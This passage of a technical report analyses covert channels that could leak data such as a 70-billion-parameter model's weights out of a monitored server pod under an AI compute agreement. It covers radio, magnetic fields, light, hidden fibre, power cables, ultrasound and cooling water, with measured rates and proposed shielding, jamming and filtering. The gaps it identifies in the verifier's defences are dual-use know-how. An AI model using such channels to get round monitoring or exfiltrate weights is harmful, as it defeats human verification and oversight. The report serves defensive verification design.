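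*Decision Feedback-Aided Known-Interference Cancellation* (Pärlin, Byman et al., 2025) measured how an unknown signal disturbs a receiver's estimate of the jamming. When the signal was about 50 dB above the receiver's noise floor, the jamming left after cancellation was still at least 20 dB above that floor. Decoding the signal, rebuilding it and subtracting it before estimating the jamming again reduced the leftover jamming to 8 dB or less above the floor. This works only if the receiver knows the signal's general structure, which a verifier normally wouldn't know for a hidden transmitter or a server's stray emissions.

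Any error in P changes the limit by the same factor. If a transmitter can hide a signal 20 dB stronger than the verifier assumed, a limit of 1 kbit/s becomes 100 kbit/s. An error of 40 dB makes it about 10 Mbit/s. The verifier can test its sensors with its own transmitters, but the results cover only the kinds of transmitter its engineers have thought of. Cankaya points out that a prover could rehearse attacks in secret on a replica of the verifier's equipment and use only the reliable ones at the real site.

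MIRI suggests keeping the prover uncertain about how sensitive the verifier's sensors are. The verifier might announce only that their sensitivity exceeds 50 dB. This is hard to reconcile with Cankaya's requirement that both sides check that the sensors behave as specified, since a prover that can examine a sensor can probably measure how sensitive it is.

More sensitive alarms also go off more often by mistake. Marin and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen threshold can make their detector report leftover noise as signals, and they added a step that discards small, isolated detections. P therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the two governments are willing to investigate.

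### Receivers with several antennas

The bound treats all the jamming as noise at the hidden receiver. But a receiver with more than one antenna may be able to remove some of the jamming without knowing the seed.

*On Limitations of Friendly Jamming for Confidentiality* (Tippenhauer et al., 2013) demonstrated the problem for medical implants. Other researchers had proposed that patients wear a jammer to stop eavesdroppers from reading an implant's radio signals. In the paper's attack, the eavesdropper places two antennas at equal distances from the jammer but at unequal distances from the implant. The noise reaches both antennas at the same time, so subtracting one recording from the other cancels it. Part of the data remains because the implant's signal reaches the antennas at different times. The difference in distance can be small. In one simulated layout, with the implant and the jammer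 15 centimetres apart, it was only 6.7 centimetres, about a tenth of a wavelength.

A prover would be in a stronger position than this eavesdropper because its sender cooperates with the receiver. If the receiver gets one bit in five wrong, the sender can add error correction and still deliver messages at up to about 28% of the original rate. If the antennas can cancel 30 dB of noise, the verifier's limit rises a thousandfold, from 1 kbit/s to about 1 Mbit/s.

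One remedy is to place the jammer much closer to the transmitter than half a wavelength, which is about 6 centimetres at the 2.4 GHz used by Wi-Fi. That is feasible for an implant but not for a transmitter that could be anywhere in a rack. Using several jammers would force the attacker to use more antennas, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *Enhancing Resilience Against Jamming Attacks* (2025) describes a group of cooperating receivers that suppresses several jamming signals at once. The legitimate sender can keep transmitting while the receivers measure the jamming. With enough receivers, the group performs almost as well as it would without jamming.

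An enclosure may offer better protection. A listener with several antennas can separate signal from noise only if the two reach the antennas by different paths. *Towards an AI-Driven Universal Anti-Jamming Solution with Convolutional Interference Cancellation Network* (2022) notes that a receiver with several antennas cannot tell apart two transmitters in line with it. A metal box with a single small opening should have much the same effect, because the signal and the noise come out together and every antenna outside picks up the same mixture.

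A real pod needs a door and openings for air, water and cables. The mixture may differ between openings, and a prover with an antenna at each could then start subtracting again. Placing a separate noise source near every opening would make this harder. All of this is inferred from geometry, as none of these antenna studies tested an enclosure around servers.

An enclosure around the whole pod does not stop signals from reaching a receiver in another rack inside it. Echoes from the walls might help the receiver by giving its antennas more distinct mixtures of signals to compare. The verifier would have to rely on the metal between the racks and on searches, which are more likely to find a set of spaced antennas than a single one.

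### From radio bench to server rack

Nobody appears to have built look-through jamming for a server rack. MIRI includes it in a design that still needs a prototype. The subtraction experiments used cables, an echo-free chamber or a single antenna on the public 2.4 GHz band, with noise between 4 and 80 MHz wide. The worked example needs noise across 1 GHz, and a hidden radio could use frequencies well outside that range. A metal enclosure full of running servers would also have far more echoes and stray emissions than these set-ups. A prototype would first need to establish P. Its builders could do this by hiding transmitters of known strength in a working rack and turning up their power until the alarm went off.

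## What can radio, magnetic fields and light carry, and what stops them?

The currents inside a running computer change millions or billions of times a second, and every changing current gives off electromagnetic waves, with its wire acting as an antenna. The strongest stray signals come from clocks, the steady pulses that keep a machine's components in step, because a clock concentrates its power near one frequency. The work that a clock drives slightly changes the strength of its signal, so a program can turn an ordinary server into a radio transmitter by varying the work it does. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of such attacks, lists transmitters made from video cards, network cables and hard drive cables.

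Purpose-built transmitters can send data much faster than anyone has managed by radio with unmodified hardware. A cheap Wi-Fi chip carries hundreds of megabits per second. *USBee* (Guri, Monitz and Elovici, 2016) mentions COTTONMOUTH, a USB connector with a radio hidden inside, which appeared in a leaked catalogue from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Inspectors might find a planted chip, but a stock server running the wrong program has no added hardware to find. If an agreement had to start quickly, MIRI would first address the fast channels that need no hidden hardware, chiefly radio emissions from stock components and signals on power cables.

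### Radio from unmodified computers

The fastest radio channel that MIRI found for stock hardware is *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020). A program without administrator rights sent data by varying the signal from the memory's clock on two Dell desktops with DDR3 memory, which is now long out of date. With the antenna close to the machine, where the signal was strongest, the researchers received 300,000 bits per second with fewer than 1% errors. With the antenna in the next office, behind 15 centimetres of concrete, and the computer half a metre from the wall, they received 100,000 bits per second with fewer than 0.5% errors. At 300,000 bits per second, sending out the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take about three weeks.

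Zhan and colleagues stopped at that speed but say a higher one is possible in theory. They picked up a usable signal about 3 metres from a computer in a metal case, and more than 8 metres away when they replaced the metal side panel with glass.

Most other results are much slower. Zhan and colleagues list three earlier radio channels at 480 to 1,000 bits per second, and *RAMBO* (2024), which also uses memory, reached hundreds of bits per second. In *SPECTER* (2026), Choi, Jung and Yoon switched the power to USB devices on and off. They sent at most 1 bit per second to someone watching the attached device, and they could receive the radio signal only with an antenna touching the cable.

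Published rates also depend heavily on test conditions. The older GSMem paper reported 0.087% errors at 1,000 bits per second. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment in an ordinary office with a cheaper receiver, the error rate was 4.7%. Behind the concrete wall, it was 38% for one of the two Dells and 5.5% for the other, which had a leakier case and less background noise around its clock frequency.

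### From a desktop to a rack

Nobody seems to have measured how much data a program can send by radio from a full rack of AI accelerators. Several differences from the desktop tests would lower the rate. Accelerators keep their main memory in the same package as the processor, and the connections between them are only a few millimetres long, which should make them poor antennas at 800 MHz. The servers' ordinary processors still have separate memory. A rack also holds dozens of nearly identical machines whose clocks run at almost the same frequency, so their signals would interfere with one another. Yu, Fu and colleagues complain that earlier work on memory emissions assumed an ideal radio environment and equipment that never moved.

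The prover's control over the rack has the opposite effect. The prover can quieten neighbouring machines while one machine sends, or make many machines send the same signal together.

The one measurement with GPUs used consumer cards in a desktop. Xiao, Feng and Han, in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (2026), received 133 bits per second from an unshielded machine up to 14 metres away, with an error rate below 0.7%, using a directional antenna tuned near 5.5 GHz. They had designed the sender for a slower, magnetic channel and left it unchanged for this test, so 133 bits per second is not the limit of the radio signal at that distance.

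A sender can also reach farther by sending data more slowly, spreading each bit over a long time and a wide band so that the receiver can recover a signal much weaker than the noise. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When LoRa Meets EMR*, used this approach to challenge the common view that stray emissions are short-range and easily shielded. The Shannon–Hartley theorem still limits the data rate of such signals, so those that barely get through a wall are slow.

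Until someone measures a real rack, a verifier would be prudent to assume that unmodified servers can leak data at least as fast as the old Dells. That rate is 60 times a 5 kbit/s limit, even without hidden hardware.

### Radio going in

In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) looked for the reverse effect, in which a device without a radio receives radio signals. The metal tracks on a circuit board pick up radio waves, and the circuits that many small chips use to measure voltages can detect the resulting signal. They tested 14 devices, including a hobby drone and eight hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, some of them advertised as air-gapped. All 14 responded to radio signals at some frequency below 1 GHz.

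They sent data to one of these, an ordinary development board, at 1,000 bits per second with a 20-watt transmitter. Reception was perfect at 3 metres, but at 20 metres the board got 6.2% of the bits wrong, which standard error correction could repair. The paper also mentions rates of up to 100,000 bits per second, but the evidence is a recording that still shows a recognisable pattern of alternating ones and zeros. They did not decode a message at that speed.

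These were bare boards rather than servers, but servers contain similar small controllers, for example to manage fans and power supplies, so the effect may well carry over. A message would still have to get from the controller to the accelerators. The method also needs a strong signal. About 0.2 milliwatts reached the board at 20 metres, while a mobile phone can work with less than a billionth of a milliwatt. A sensor near the racks should detect such a transmission immediately.

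A planted receiver would be harder to detect, because it could use a much fainter signal and would emit almost nothing itself. The verifier would have to find it in a search, or cut it off from signals with metal shielding and jamming.

### One millimetre of steel

A metal wall stops radio waves in two ways. The wave drives currents in the surface, and these currents send most of its power back. The rest enters the metal and dies away, losing the same fraction of its strength over every equal stretch of depth. The skin depth, δ, is the distance over which the field falls to about 37% of its value, a loss of 8.7 dB:

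δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. MIRI gives a skin depth of about 7 micrometres for mild steel at 800 MHz, the frequency of one of the Dells' memory clocks. One millimetre of steel is about 140 skin depths thick and absorbs more than 1,200 dB. A 200 dB loss would reduce the output of a large power station to a fraction of a billionth of a watt.

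Thinner metal is often enough. When Staat and colleagues wrapped their board's plastic case in aluminium foil, they no longer saw any response to the transmitter.

The skin depth grows as the frequency falls, because the frequency is in the denominator. For copper at 50 hertz it is about 9 millimetres. A typical enclosure wall is one millimetre thick, a small fraction of the skin depth in copper or aluminium at that frequency, so slow magnetic fields pass through a wall of either metal almost unchanged.

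### Magnetic fields

*ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) showed that a program can send data through magnetic fields by varying the load on a computer's processor. This changes the current in the supply wires, and so the magnetic field around them, at frequencies below 50 hertz. The researchers calculated that metal boxes with walls 0.5 to 3 millimetres thick weaken such a field by 5 dB at most.

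MIRI's summary of the result, 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres through a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields), combines numbers from different tests. Guri and colleagues tried rates of up to 40 bits per second, and their sensor could detect a server's field at up to 150 centimetres. Their measurement through a Faraday cage was of a steady 4.7-hertz tone from a desktop 100 centimetres away, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.8 dB. If that ratio held across the whole 50-hertz band, the Shannon–Hartley limit would be about 100 bits per second. A related experiment, MAGNETO, used a smartphone's compass sensor as the receiver. MIRI gives its rate as 5 bits per second over 12.5 centimetres, through a shielding bag.

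Xiao and colleagues got better results with GPUs, in the main part of their study. They used the magnetic field of the wires that power a graphics card, which carry roughly 8 to 38 amps. They produced signals at hundreds of hertz rather than tens, and received them with a sensor that costs about three dollars. The best of three consumer cards sent 133 bits per second with 1.2% errors to a sensor 10 centimetres from the computer. With the computer inside a Faraday cage and the sensor in a nearby drawer, they received 72 bits per second with 0.9% errors.

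A pod could produce a much stronger field. In the ODINI tests, the field of a 12-core server grew 18-fold as the number of active threads rose from two to twelve. A prover could make hundreds of GPUs change their load at the same time, but a verifier that measures the pod's power consumption would probably also see these swings.

MIRI's defences leave out magnetic channels because low frequencies limit how fast they can carry data. Experiments with unmodified hardware support this, as the fastest reached well below 1 kbit/s. The omission is harder to justify for planted hardware, because a wall of 1-millimetre aluminium absorbs only about 10 dB at 10 kilohertz. A channel 10 kilohertz wide can carry 10 kbit/s if the signal is as strong as the noise, and a well-made pair of coils, one on each side of the wall, might achieve that. But 10 kbit/s is a theoretical ceiling, not a demonstrated rate.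 The fastest coils that MIRI mentions sent only 100 bits per second through such a wall, at 2 kilohertz.

Steel shielding and a clear space around the enclosure are two cheap measures that would weaken the magnetic signal. Steel responds strongly to slow magnetic fields, which shortens its skin depth. Assuming a relative permeability of 100, a millimetre of steel absorbs about 45 dB at 10 kilohertz. The clear space helps because a magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance once that distance is well beyond the size of the source, so doubling it weakens the signal by 18 dB. The field falls more slowly close to a large machine. In the ODINI tests, the server's field dropped only 23-fold between 10 centimetres and 1 metre.

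### Vents, doors and cables

A solid metal sheet blocks radio waves so well that practically everything that escapes does so through openings, such as the gaps around a door. A gap leaks strongly once its length approaches half a wavelength, however narrow it is. That length is 19 centimetres at 800 MHz and less than 3 centimetres at 5.5 GHz, the frequency in the GPU experiment. Builders of shielded rooms therefore line the door frame with springy metal contacts, which wear with use and need regular checks.

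A metal cable that passes through the wall is worse than a hole, since it can pick up a signal on one side and radiate it on the other. When Staat and colleagues removed their board's USB cable, one of the board's reception paths stopped working because the cable had been acting as the antenna. Power cables need filters where they cross the wall. Data links can use glass fibre, which does not conduct and can pass through the wall in a narrow metal tube.

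Air needs large openings, and engineers fill these with honeycomb, a panel of deep, narrow metal cells. Each cell is a waveguide, a hollow metal tube that conducts radio waves only above a certain frequency. Below this cut-off frequency the wave does not fit across the tube and fades along its length. For a round tube of diameter d, with c as the speed of light, the cut-off is:

f_c = 0.586 × c / d

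A wave of frequency f below the cut-off loses, over a tube of length L:

A = 32 × (L / d) × √(1 − (f / f_c)²) decibels

A hexagonal cell 6 millimetres wide and 25 millimetres deep, treated as a circle, has a cut-off of 29 GHz. The loss through it is 133 dB at 800 MHz and 125 dB at 10 GHz. A real panel blocks somewhat less because thousands of cells leak side by side.

The same panel is nearly transparent above 29 GHz. Manufacturers sell radio chips that work at 60 GHz and carry gigabits per second, so a prover that planted one could send data through the vent. Blocking 60 GHz would require cells less than 3 millimetres wide.

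Halving both the width and the depth of a honeycomb cell doubles its cut-off frequency and keeps the low-frequency loss the same, but it also roughly doubles the resistance to air at a given speed. Water carries away most of the heat in a modern AI rack, but air still has to remove a considerable amount. If each rack gives 20 kilowatts to the air and the air warms by 15 degrees, eight racks need almost 9 cubic metres of air per second. At 3 metres per second, the enclosure would need about 3 square metres of honeycomb for the incoming air and the same again for the outgoing air.

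MIRI's design therefore combines honeycomb mesh with ducts that turn through at least two right angles. A duct wide enough for this much air can also carry most of the relevant radio frequencies, so some of the radio power will reflect around the corners. MIRI gives no figure for the radio loss at each bend, and relies on jamming to counter the signals that get through the ducts.

### Light and hidden fibre

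The bends are clearly useful against light, which passes straight through a honeycomb. Servers and network switches have many small indicator lights, and software can make many of them blink faster than the eye can follow. Zhan and colleagues list earlier experiments that sent 20 bits per second with a monitor's power light, 450 with the lights on a keyboard and 4,000 with a hard drive's activity light.

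Light can carry data inwards too. According to a comparison by Staat and colleagues, one group used a laser to send 18,200 bits per second over 25 metres to an indicator lamp, which works as a crude light sensor, and another used infrared light to send 100 bits per second to a camera 130 metres away. Security cameras are a particular concern because they can see the lamps of a whole row of racks, and many have built-in infrared lamps. In an earlier experiment, Guri and colleagues used such cameras to carry messages in both directions.

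All these channels need a line of sight, or at least a reflection, so an opaque enclosure with dark, bent air ducts stops them. Tape over the lamps would stop most of those that send data out.

Optical fibre is much harder to deal with. A fibre with its protective coating is about a quarter of a millimetre thick, and MIRI warns that it could be hidden inside practically any solid object, such as the insulation of a power cable or part of a rack's frame. The transceivers at each end are ordinary equipment, and MIRI prices those that run at 200 or 400 gigabits per second at hundreds of dollars each. At 400 gigabits per second, sending the 70-billion-parameter model out of the pod would take less than two seconds.

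Metal shielding and the verifier's radio noise, the two main defences against radio, don't affect a hidden fibre because its light stays inside the glass. A test for radio leaks would not reveal the hole for the fibre either, since an opening a quarter of a millimetre wide has a cut-off frequency of about 700 GHz.

Keeping fibre out is therefore a matter of controlling every object that crosses the boundary. The verifier can supply the wall panels and the fittings for cables and pipes, trace each declared fibre from end to end, and replace a short section of anything else with a piece of its own that contains no continuous path for light. A visible gap between the racks and the enclosure, which MIRI wants anyway to prevent electrical contact, would make a stray strand easier to notice. (The prover could also add a hidden signal to the light in a fibre that the verifier already monitors, which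 calls for different measures.)

### Why not build secure rooms?

Governments have long protected their own secrets from this kind of leak. TEMPEST was the NSA's codename for emission security, and the agency and its allies knew of the problem before van Eck publicly demonstrated it in 1985. In the 1990s Kuhn and Anderson showed that malicious software could deliberately shape a screen's radio emissions. Guri and colleagues mention two sets of emission limits for equipment, NATO's SDIP-27 and the American NSTISSAM series. For buildings, Intelligence Community Directive 705 governs the rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence, and NSA 94-106 is a specification for shielded enclosures.

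According to tests that MIRI cites, some enclosures built to NSA 94-106 weaken radio signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by 100 dB, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power. A pod inside such an enclosure would have little chance of communicating by radio at those frequencies, even with planted hardware.

The specification suits a sealed room with modest needs for power and air. But a pod has 64 power cables, 6 square metres of vents on the assumptions above, pipes for cooling water, and up to several hundred fibres if it takes part in training. The room reaches 100 dB only if every opening does. Technicians also have to open the door to replace failed parts. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 174 such rooms. MIRI expects meeting the standard under these conditions to take complex and costly work at every opening.

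The standards also don't quite match what a verifier needs. Staat and colleagues point out that conventional emission tests measure what a device sends out, so passing them does not guarantee that the device cannot receive. The verifier also does not need near-zero leakage. In the earlier example with a 1 GHz band, the metal between racks only had to provide 14 to 23 dB of attenuation when combined with jamming and sensors.

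MIRI therefore proposes a plain box of sheet steel. A box for a pod of eight racks would take 68 square metres of 1-millimetre sheet, weighing about half a tonne. The raw steel would cost less than $450, and cutting and assembling it would cost more than that. Nobody has published a measurement of such a box around working servers, so its attenuation is unknown, but the test is simple. An inspector switches on the jammer inside and measures what comes through the seams, ducts and cable fittings at every frequency a planted radio might use. The test would have to be repeated after maintenance, since a badly closed door could undo most of the shielding.

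## What can sound, power cables and cooling water carry, and what stops them?

Even the best steel box around a pod has to let in electricity, water and air, and stand on a floor. Any of these can carry a signal out. Power cables are the most urgent problem, because sound and cooling water matter mainly if the prover has hidden devices in the racks.

### Power cables

A program can send data along a power cable by varying the processor's load. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) clamped a simple current sensor around the cable and plugged it into a laptop's audio input. They received 1,000 bits per second from a desktop computer without errors. The signal from a 12-core server was weaker. They received 100 bits per second from it without errors, but just under 1% of the bits were wrong at 200 bits per second, and a quarter were wrong at 500.

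When Guri and colleagues moved the sensor to the building's main electrical panel, the desktop's rate dropped to 10 bits per second with 4% errors. The signal loses only about 10 dB per kilometre of wiring at these frequencies, so most of the drop came from other equipment's noise. They suggest that a better signalling scheme would reach 4,000 bits per second at the computer's own cable. Their own formulas give 3,000, and the scheme would need a wider band than their receiver could record, so the 4,000 figure is doubtful.

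A receiver can pick up a computer's signal without being on the computer's own cable. Shao, Islam and Ren (2020), in *Your Noise, My Signal*, picked up the electrical noise of a desktop's power supply from elsewhere in the building's power network. Their slides give a maximum of about 30 bits per second. Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026), in *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, tested a rack of servers. A program inside a virtual machine switched between full load and idle, and the researchers read 1 bit per second from another outlet on the same circuit.

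None of these experiments used AI accelerators, whose power draw can swing much more. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*, ran programs without special privileges on six Nvidia GPUs. They made the power draw of an A100, a data-centre chip, swing by 135 watts up to 5,000 times a second, and that of a consumer card by 248 watts up to 6,000 times a second.

The measurement was taken on the card's 12-volt supply, inside the computer. The capacitors in a server's power supply would smooth out part of the swing, and nobody seems to have measured how much reaches the mains cable. If a signal 5 kHz wide arrived there 20 dB above the noise, the Shannon–Hartley limit would be about 33 kbit/s. That is well above a single-digit kilobit allowance, and the channel would need no planted hardware.

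A planted device could send data far faster. Consumer modems can run a home network over mains wiring, and MIRI treats several megabits per second as the minimum a hidden one could achieve.

### What a power filter lets through

The standard defence is a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. The simplest kind has a coil in line with the cable and a capacitor between the cable and earth. The coil resists rapid changes in current, and the capacitor gives them an easy path to earth. The filter starts to block at about:

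f_c = 1 / (2π × √(L × C))

Here L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitance. A coil of 100 microhenries and a capacitor of 2.5 microfarads give a cut-off of 10 kHz. Above that frequency, the loss grows by 40 dB for every tenfold rise in frequency, so in theory the filter weakens a 1 MHz signal by 80 dB. Real filters do worse at high frequencies, because a signal can leak from one turn of the coil to the next. Better filters use several stages. MIRI considers this part of the problem solved, because several companies sell filters tested to the NSA's classified standards.

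Low frequencies are harder to block. Mains current alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and the filter has to pass it at full power. According to MIRI, the passband (the range of frequencies a filter lets through) has to extend to at least ten times the mains frequency, or the filter will waste too much power. Lowering the cut-off from 10 kHz to 1 kHz requires a hundredfold increase in L × C, the coil's inductance times the capacitor's capacitance. A larger coil takes more of the supply voltage, and a larger capacitor draws more current of its own.

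The signals in the *PowerHammer* tests were all below 24 kHz, and *PowerHammer* notes that most power-line filters would let them through. Ordinary filters start to work at much higher frequencies because manufacturers design them to meet limits on electrical interference, which in the United States begin at 150 or 450 kHz.

Even filters for secure rooms typically have a passband of some kilohertz. MIRI works out what a 10 kHz passband could carry:

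Signal as strong as the noise (0 dB): 10,000 × log₂(1 + 1) = 10 kbit/s

Signal 100 times as strong (20 dB): 10,000 × log₂(1 + 100) ≈ 67 kbit/s

A pod with 64 cables could therefore leak between 0.64 and 4.3 Mbit/s even through filters that work properly. At the higher rate, leaking the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take a day and a half.

### Noise on the cable, or a buffer

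MIRI proposes to cover the passband with a version of look-through jamming that never pauses, and expects this to reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. Together, 64 cables could then carry between 0.6 and 6 kbit/s, roughly the whole allowance.

The noise may have to be very strong, though. To hold 64 cables to 1 kbit/s in total, the verifier can allow each about 16 bit/s, which requires noise with about 900 times the signal's power, or 30 times its current. If a rack draws 120 kilowatts through eight cables at 240 volts, and a program varies this by 1%, each cable carries a signal of about 0.6 amps. The noise would then have to be nearly 19 amps on every cable. A device that can inject that much current is unlikely to be as cheap as MIRI hopes.

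Sensors might force the prover to use a weaker signal. But the verifier can subtract only its own noise from the sensor readings, and a rack's normal power draw can vary by much more than 1% as its chips switch tasks. A small deliberate variation would be hard to find among these changes.

A power buffer might work better. Shao and colleagues list uninterruptible power supplies, which can draw on a battery, among their defences. A battery or capacitor bank with suitable electronics could draw a steady current from the mains while the racks' demand fluctuates. It would need little storage, since covering a 100-kilowatt swing for a tenth of a second takes 10 kilojoules, or about 3 watt-hours. But the electronics would have to handle the pod's full power, and the verifier would have to control them.

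If the buffer smoothed out all power swings faster than 10 hertz, the pod could still send about 130 bits per second with a signal 40 dB above the noise. Nobody has tested a buffer for this purpose, but Ji and colleagues mention that Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have worked on rack-level energy storage because the swings also cause trouble for the grid.

Whichever device the verifier chooses has to sit where the cable leaves the enclosure. Guri and colleagues point out that a jammer at the electrical panel does not protect the cable between the computer and the panel. The device must also cover the safety earth wire, which leaves the rack too, without breaking the connection that protects people from electric shock.

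The gap that MIRI wants between the racks and the enclosure deals with signals in the bare metal of their frames and walls.

### Sound in air

AI servers generally have no loudspeakers, but other parts make noise that a program can control. Researchers have sent data with the sound of fans and hard drives, although fans can't signal quickly because they take time to speed up and slow down. The Register (2020) described an attack that varied the processor's workload to make the power supply emit sound at chosen frequencies.

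Choi and colleagues list data rates of 10 to 166 bits per second for ordinary loudspeakers and up to 20 for the small speaker on a motherboard. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) used a computer's speakers to send data to a smartwatch at 20 bits per second, or 50 milliseconds per bit, with sounds above 18 kHz, which most adults cannot hear. Links that don't need to be hidden can be faster. The survey *Ubiquitous Acoustic Sensing on Commodity IoT Devices* (2019) includes a link of 5.6 kbit/s over 2 metres and one of 16 bits per second over 25 metres.

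Purpose-built devices are much faster, because they can use frequencies far above human hearing. *Indoor airborne ultrasonic wireless communication using OFDM methods* (Jiang and Wright, 2017) tested two kinds of ultrasonic transducer, devices that turn electrical signals into sound and back. A commercial part designed for autofocus cameras sent 180 kbit/s over 6 metres and 45 kbit/s over 11 metres. A laboratory prototype with an opening 10 millimetres across sent 800 kbit/s over 0.7 metres, or 720 kbit/s after allowing for the calibration signals it needed. Sending the 70-billion-parameter model at 800 kbit/s would take eight days.

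Jiang and Wright worked in good conditions: they aligned the transducers with a laser, in a room with no ultrasonic noise that they could detect, and sent bursts of less than a tenth of a second. But their data rates were still below the theoretical limit. At the signal-to-noise ratios they measured, the Shannon–Hartley formula allows about 235 kbit/s over 6 metres and 1.6 Mbit/s over 0.7 metres.

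The metal enclosure that blocks radio also blocks sound. Steel is so much denser and stiffer than air that it reflects almost all the sound energy that reaches it. MIRI puts the loss through one panel at about 88 dB, which is appropriate for a thick plate. For a 1-millimetre sheet and sound arriving head-on, the usual formula gives a loss of about 70 dB at 50 kHz and 85 dB at 300 kHz. Sound that arrives at an angle can get through more easily.

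The air ducts are a weaker point. MIRI estimates that each right-angle bend weakens ultrasound by 15 to 25 dB. Two bends would cut the 6-metre link from 180 kbit/s to a theoretical limit between about 24 bit/s and 2.3 kbit/s. A prover could recover some of the loss with a louder transmitter or a receiver at the mouth of the duct. The verifier could line the duct with sound-absorbing foam and add noise, with short pauses for a sensor to listen.

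Inspections should also work well against transducers. MIRI expects them to be hard to hide because they need direct contact with the air to be effective and have no normal use in a server.

### Sound in solids

Sound travels better through metal than through air, and metal can carry much higher frequencies. In the fastest experiment that MIRI found, Lawry and colleagues (2013) sent 17.37 Mbit/s through a steel wall 63.5 millimetres thick, which is thicker than any part of a server rack. Sending the 70-billion-parameter model at that speed would take nine hours. Another group sent 2 Mbit/s through 50 millimetres of aluminium.

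These experiments used transducers pressed against clean, flat surfaces, with a gel to keep air out of the joint. A rack has bolts, paint and folded sheet metal, which scatter and absorb sound. A third result that MIRI cites suggests how much a complicated path matters. Two thin steel plates separated by 100 millimetres of fluid carried 19.2 kbit/s. Nobody appears to have measured the data rate a signal could achieve from one rack to another through the floor.

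An air gap between racks is an effective barrier because sound has to cross from steel to air and back. The racks can also stand on rubber or spring mounts. In theory, a mount on which the rack naturally bounces 10 times a second weakens a 1 kHz vibration by 80 dB. Real mounts do worse at high frequencies because sound can travel through the rubber or spring itself, so the verifier would have to test them with ultrasound.

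MIRI calls this defence trivial, apart from the coolant pipes. But power cables and cable trays also connect a rack to its surroundings, and thick copper conducts sound well. Flexible sections and soft clamps would probably help.

An optical fibre that the verifier already monitors could also serve as a microphone. Vibration slightly stretches the glass, which changes the light inside it, and commercial instruments use this effect to record sound along kilometres of fibre. A hidden device in a rack could shake the fibre, and the prover could read the vibration from the far end without changing the data the fibre carries.

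MIRI lists a commercial instrument that records frequencies up to 50 kHz. MIRI infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB from an experiment with a sound source in air, 2 metres from the fibre. These figures give a limit of about 415 kbit/s. Direct contact with the fibre would avoid roughly 30 dB of loss and raise the limit to about 0.9 Mbit/s. The verifier can block this channel by ending each fibre at its own device on the boundary, which converts the light to an electrical signal and sends new light onwards.

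### Cooling water as a path for sound

The pipes that carry away a rack's heat lead straight out of the enclosure, and the water inside them carries ultrasound very well. *Mbps Experimental Acoustic Through-Tissue Communications* (2016) reports sending 120 Mbit/s through water with a 20 MHz transducer. The intended use was medical implants, which need only a short range.

A long pipe could not carry data at that speed, because water at room temperature absorbs close to 90 dB per metre at 20 MHz. The loss is proportional to the square of the frequency, so at 1 MHz it is only about 0.2 dB per metre. A signal 1 MHz wide and as strong as the noise could carry 1 Mbit/s. Bends, valves and pump noise would reduce this, and MIRI found few good experiments on real pipes. The closest one reached 4 Mbit/s, but it sent the signal across layers of steel and water rather than along a pipe.

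### Cooling water as a wire

Water also conducts electricity, though poorly, so a hidden device could apply a small changing voltage to the coolant, and a sensitive receiver outside could detect it. MIRI estimates how much data this could carry through a column of treated water 2 metres long and 1 square centimetre in cross-section.

The column's resistance is about 20 million ohms. Any resistor produces a small random voltage because of its warmth, and over a bandwidth of 100 kHz this one produces about 200 microvolts. A transmitter that applies 10 millivolts is 50 times as strong in voltage and 2,500 times as strong in power, which is 34 dB. The limit is then:

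C = 100,000 × log₂(1 + 2,500) ≈ 1.1 Mbit/s

MIRI gives 1.5 Mbit/s for the same inputs, which appears to be a mistake. It calls the estimate unverified and cautiously summarizes it as "hundreds of kbps".

The 100 kHz bandwidth is the least certain input. Water in a pipe forms a capacitor with any grounded metal nearby, which weakens fast signals. For a resistance of 20 million ohms, a bandwidth of 100 kHz implies a capacitance of only 0.08 picofarads, and a 2-metre pipe beside grounded metal would probably have far more. A hundred times that capacitance would reduce the bandwidth to 1 kHz and the calculated data rate to about 18 kbit/s. A good receiver could recover some of the weakened signal above 1 kHz, so 18 kbit/s is not a firm limit. Nobody has measured the channel, although a pump, a hose and two electrodes would be enough for a first test.

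The electrical path looks easy to block by grounding, though grounding does nothing against sound. MIRI suggests grounding both the metal pipes and the water inside them to the enclosure. A stretch of bare metal pipe with a good connection to the enclosure should be enough, because the metal draws off the current. In an ideal pipe, the voltage in the water drops by about 42 dB over a length equal to the pipe's diameter, so even a short section would leave almost no voltage.

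### Letting the water fall

MIRI proposes stopping sound by breaking the column of cooling water. The water would fall through air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure, and connecting the tank's water to the enclosure would ground the water. Inspectors could also see whether anyone had threaded a cable or fibre through the pipe.

Letting the cooling water fall through air into a tank should weaken sound travelling through the water by about 59 dB, because only about a thousandth of the sound's power passes from water into air, and the same fraction passes from air back into water. The water has to break into drops, since an unbroken stream could still carry sound and current, and the inlet pipe must not touch the tank. Splashing would also add some noise that helps mask a signal.

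MIRI doesn't discuss how the tank would affect the cooling system. The loop that cools AI chips is normally sealed and pressurized, and an open tank would break the seal and release the pressure. If eight racks each put 100 kilowatts of heat into the water and warm it by 10 degrees, the pod needs about 19 litres of water per second. Pumping that water back up to 2 bar takes about 4 kilowatts plus the pump's losses, which is small compared with the 800 kilowatts of heat. Controlling the water level is harder. If the outgoing pump stopped while the incoming one kept running, an empty 200-litre tank would overflow in about 10 seconds, close to racks that cost millions of dollars each.

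Falling water also picks up air. The oxygen corrodes metal, and bubbles can collect in the narrow channels of the plates that cool the chips. An open tank lets in dust and microbes, which can block the same channels. The water flows both in and out, so the verifier would need a break in each direction.

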